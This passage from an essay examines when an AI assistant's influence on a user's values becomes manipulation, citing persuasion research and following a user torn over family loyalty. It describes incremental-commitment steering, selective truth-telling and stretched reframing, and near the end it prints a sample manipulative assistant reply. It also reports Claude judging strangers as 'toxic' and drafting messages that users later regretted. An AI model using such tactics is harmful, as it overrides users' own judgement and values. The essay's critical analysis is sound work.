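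Each assistant strengthened the inclination it had argued from and left the other unchanged. Immediately after the discussions, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in deontological inclination and 0.98 in utilitarian inclination. Two weeks later, the gaps were 0.53 and 0.73. Lyu and colleagues call this decay slight, though the deontological gap had shrunk by two-fifths. They also conclude that people had deeply internalised the principles, which is hard to establish because the final test reused dilemmas that people had already discussed and may have remembered. In a second experiment, the shifts carried over to people's views on contested public policies, which partly answers this objection.

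If an assistant can do this with abstract principles in one session, it could plausibly sway a user who has just begun to doubt that family comes first. That user has also recently been let down and may be looking for permission to care less.

### When changing someone's mind is welcome

An assistant can influence a user without wronging them. The best case for an assistant that disagrees comes from a 2024 experiment in *Science* by Costello, Pennycook and Rand, in which conversations with an AI weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories, and the effect lasted. A person who drops a false belief because of evidence they can check keeps their own values and can act on them better. Suppose the user has begun to doubt family loyalty because a cousin claims that the brother gambled the money away. If the brother has sent hospital bills for the full amount, the assistant should point out that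 the bills don't fit the cousin's story, even if this affects how the user feels about family.

But Costello and colleagues reported in 2026 that language models can also effectively persuade people to believe conspiracy theories. People can't easily tell when they are being persuaded with false claims. In the comparison with expert persuaders, the share of false claims in a conversation had almost no correlation (0.05) with people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up. Correcting the user about the hospital bills is justified because the correction is true, whether or not it persuades them. No record can settle whether family should come first, so an assistant can't defend changing the user's mind about that in the same way.

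### Arguing from the user's own values

An assistant might try to avoid imposing its values by arguing from the user's. Psychologists call this *moral reframing*, which means presenting a position in terms of values that the listener already holds and the speaker may not. *Willingness to Use Moral Reframing* (Isiminger and Giner-Sorolla, 2024) gives the example of persuading American conservatives to support same-sex marriage by appealing to family values and national cohesion. The speaker appeals to the listener's values to argue for a conclusion the listener doesn't share. Unlike ordinary reframing, moral reframing aims to lead the listener to a position the speaker has already chosen.

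In *Moral reframing*, Feinberg and Willer (2019) present the technique as a remedy for a "moral empathy gap" between liberals and conservatives. Several experiments have found that it works, including a field experiment that tailored conversations about abortion to each person's stated values, but others have found no benefit. Results with AI are mixed too. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, people rated AI-written messages as more persuasive when the messages matched their political ideology. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found that customised messages were not clearly better than a generic one. In the 2025 experiments in the UK, models that used moral reframing were significantly less persuasive than models simply instructed to be persuasive. Developers therefore have little reason to fear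 that appealing to users' values will make an assistant irresistible, but they still have to decide whether it should make such appeals.

People who use the technique have mixed feelings about it. Isiminger and Giner-Sorolla asked 249 American liberals to choose a message that would win conservatives over to environmental policies. Most (73%) chose the one in conservative terms, usually because they thought it would work, but participants on the whole felt more honest about the one in liberal terms. An assistant can reduce this problem by appealing to the user's value without pretending to share it, as in "Since you care about family, think about what this does to your daughter."

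The argument also has to be a good one by the user's own standards. Suppose the assistant thinks the user should put their own security first and says, "Putting family first means protecting your household." If the user has a daughter, this is a serious point they may have overlooked. But if the user lives alone, the assistant has stretched the word "family" to support its own view. Mentioning the daughter but leaving out the brother's children would be just as misleading, because they are also family and may need the money more.

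The Association for Psychological Science's *Moral Gridlock?* describes research by Kodapanakkal and colleagues in which moral framing persuaded people about as well as economic framing but could make them more resistant to compromise. Even an honest moral argument can have this effect. A user who comes to see any further help for the brother as a betrayal of their daughter may refuse to lend him even $200 for a car repair.

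### Where persuasion becomes manipulation

A useful test is whether the assistant's influence would last if the user knew exactly how it worked. Telling the user about the hospital bills passes, because the bills matter just as much once the user knows why the assistant brought them up. Stretching the word "family" fails, because it works only if the user doesn't notice. Telling the truth selectively also fails. AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) includes a warning that entirely accurate arguments can still mislead by omission.

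The techniques studied in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) show how this test applies to methods other than argument. In two experiments with a total of 14,779 adults in the UK, AI models urged people to sign real petitions. In the second, a conversation raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. All eight strategies worked, including helping people plan how they would act, building up from small commitments to larger ones, and getting people to imagine regretting inaction.

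Helping someone plan is acceptable if they have already made up their mind. Leading them to a decision through a series of small commitments is harder to defend. An assistant might ask whether the user deserves some peace, then whether they could mute their brother's number for one evening, then for a month. Each step is small, but the user never gets to consider the whole plan, and would probably object if they found out there was one. An assistant can fairly ask about regret if it asks about both choices.

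The petition experiments also suggest that persuasion is a concern even when an assistant agrees with the user. The conversations changed opinions mainly among people who didn't already support the cause, but changed behaviour mainly among people who did. If a user half wants to cut off their brother, an assistant that agrees with them might not change their beliefs but could still lead them to send the message cutting him off.

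### Handing moral judgement to an assistant

All these experiments were designed to influence people. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for influence in 1.5 million ordinary conversations with Claude from a week in December 2025. They consider a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. For instance, someone who loves a forest and has an accurate picture of it might come under pressure in a conversation with an AI and adopt the view that economic needs should come before protecting it.

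A transcript seldom shows what a person authentically values, so the researchers measured the *potential* for distortion. For value judgements, that potential arises when users delegate moral questions to the assistant. In mild cases, a user occasionally asks for the assistant's opinion but keeps their own authority. In moderate cases, the user treats the assistant as an arbiter of right and wrong ("tell me if I'm a good person"). In severe cases, the user systematically hands over moral judgement ("I only trust your ethical guidance").

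Severe cases made up between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations. At 100 million conversations a day, the researchers' illustrative figure, that would be 10,000 to 100,000 severe cases daily. Personal subjects carried more risk. The researchers found moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three distortions in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software.

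The typical exchange looks uncomfortably like one the user might have had about the brother. Someone asks "am I wrong?" or "is this manipulation?", and Claude judges a person it has never met, using words such as "toxic" or "narcissistic". In nearly all these conversations, the user had asked for the judgement, and users rarely pushed back.

In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a thumbs-up more often than average. But ratings were well below average when the conversation showed that a user had acted against their values. Some of these users had sent messages that Claude drafted and then regretted it, writing things like "it wasn't me". As with the GPT-4o update, users can reward a reply with a high rating and later wish they had ignored it.

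Sharma and colleagues found no confirmed case of a distorted value judgement. This is weak reassurance, because their method could detect one only if the user recognised the problem and mentioned it in the same conversation. The results also depend on Claude's classifications. More than 95% of its ratings came within one level of a human's, but that is a lenient standard on a four-level scale.

A deeper question is what should count as a distortion. Sharma and colleagues hold that people must discover their values for themselves, and that an AI risks disempowering them by substituting its own judgement, even with good intentions. They seem right about substitution, but people also discover their values by asking others what they think. The researchers accept that deferring to someone isn't harmful in itself. A user who asks an assistant once whether family should come first, and argues with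 the answer, is in a very different position from one who can't decide whether to ring their mother without asking the assistant.

### One assistant and millions of users

Scale matters because an assistant that moves everyone slightly towards its own view can make people more alike. Suppose people rate, from 0 to 100, how far family should come first, with an average of 60 and a standard deviation of 20. An assistant whose own view is 40 talks to everyone and moves each person a tenth of the way towards it. The average falls only to 58, but the standard deviation falls to 18. If the effect lasted and the same thing happened ten times, the standard deviation would be about 7.

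Suppose instead that the assistant mirrors everyone, pushing each person 10% further from the midpoint. Someone at 70 moves to 72, and someone at 30 moves to 28. The standard deviation rises to 22, and people who disagreed about family disagree more.

Real effects fade, so neither process would run this smoothly. The evidence for each is also indirect. Sharma and colleagues cite two studies from 2024 in which using AI made people's ideas or writing more alike, and one from 2023 in which writing with an opinionated model shifted the opinions in the finished text. None of these shows that people's values converged. On mirroring, Sun and Wang's results suggest that agreement may entrench people's views, but Conlon and Schwardmann's don't.

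Narrowing seems the more serious danger if a few assistants dominate, because each user would see a reasonable reply and nobody would notice the narrowing from inside a conversation. Competition between companies would help only if their assistants differed, but several models already lean towards independence. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues add that companies could tilt public disputes by choosing which positions their models will argue for, even if everyone had equal access to the models.

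An assistant can apply the same standard of reasoning to all users without steering them toward one conclusion. For example, it can ask each user what they have gained and given up by putting family first, and expect the answers to differ.

### Disclosure, the other side and the user's own conclusion

Disclosure is the easiest safeguard to apply, but it does little to reduce influence. According to Nature Asia, the AI in Lin and colleagues' experiments persuaded participants even though they knew it would try. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues report that labelling messages as AI-generated hasn't reduced their persuasive effect either. People still have a right to know, if only so that they can leave. It would be more useful for the assistant to disclose its own leaning, because a user who knows that it tends to favour independence can allow for that.

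Presenting the opposing case helps more, because it gives the user reasons to disagree with the assistant. Argyle argues in *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence* that democratic persuasion works properly only if people can consider reliable information about many positions. Making the two cases equally good is difficult. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, chatbots made more inaccurate claims for right-leaning candidates than for left-leaning ones, although the researchers had told all of them to stick to the facts. The number of points also matters. In the contest with expert persuaders, the total number of points predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate points did. An assistant that gives six reasons for independence and two for loyalty is therefore steering the user toward independence, even if all eight are true.

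Brevity is an underrated safeguard for the same reason. Limiting the AI to short, slow replies in that contest reduced its effect by 4.2 points, but people also felt they had learnt less. That loss may be too great when the question is factual. When the question is whether family should come first, two good reasons on each side are probably enough to start with, and a user who wants a proper argument can ask for one or use a tool like CONSIDER.

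Leaving the conclusion to the user is right in principle, but its effect is easy to overestimate. Lyu and colleagues' participants made every final judgement themselves, and their principles still shifted. Adding "but you know best" to a one-sided answer changes very little, though Sharma and colleagues found that the model they used to grade replies sometimes scored them higher for it. The assistant would do more by encouraging the user to talk to someone who has known the family for years, or to wait a week before acting on a new conviction. None of these experiments tested those suggestions, but they at least give other influences a chance to reach the user.

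### Should family come first?

A manipulative assistant might answer, "Honestly, no. Family loyalty is usually guilt in disguise, and healthy people put themselves first. If you really loved your brother, you'd let him stand on his own feet. Why not start by muting him tonight?" The assistant makes a sweeping claim without evidence, uses the user's love for the brother to support a conclusion it had already reached, and ends by suggesting a small first step. The user might well give this answer a thumbs-up.

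A better answer would be: "I lean towards thinking family deserves a great deal, but not always more than everything else, though thoughtful people disagree with me. The best argument for putting family first may be that everyone needs somebody who'll help them whether or not they've earned it. The strongest objection may be that it can leave you with too little for your own life and the other people in it. I've mostly heard about your brother during a bad year, so I wouldn't decide this based on him alone. When has putting family first felt right to you, and when hasn't it?"

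This answer will still influence the user, as would declining to give an opinion. But in it the assistant says which way it leans, gives one reason of about the same length for each side, and asks the user to draw on a lifetime of experience that the assistant knows almost nothing about. The assistant should also be willing to tell the brother the same thing if he asked.

If the user replies, "You're right, I'm done putting family first," the assistant shouldn't treat this as a success. It can point out that this goes further than anything it argued, and ask what would change in practice. The user may only mean that they won't lend money again, which is compatible with putting family first. If the user instead concludes that family does come first, despite the missed payments, the assistant has no reason to reopen the argument the next time the brother calls.
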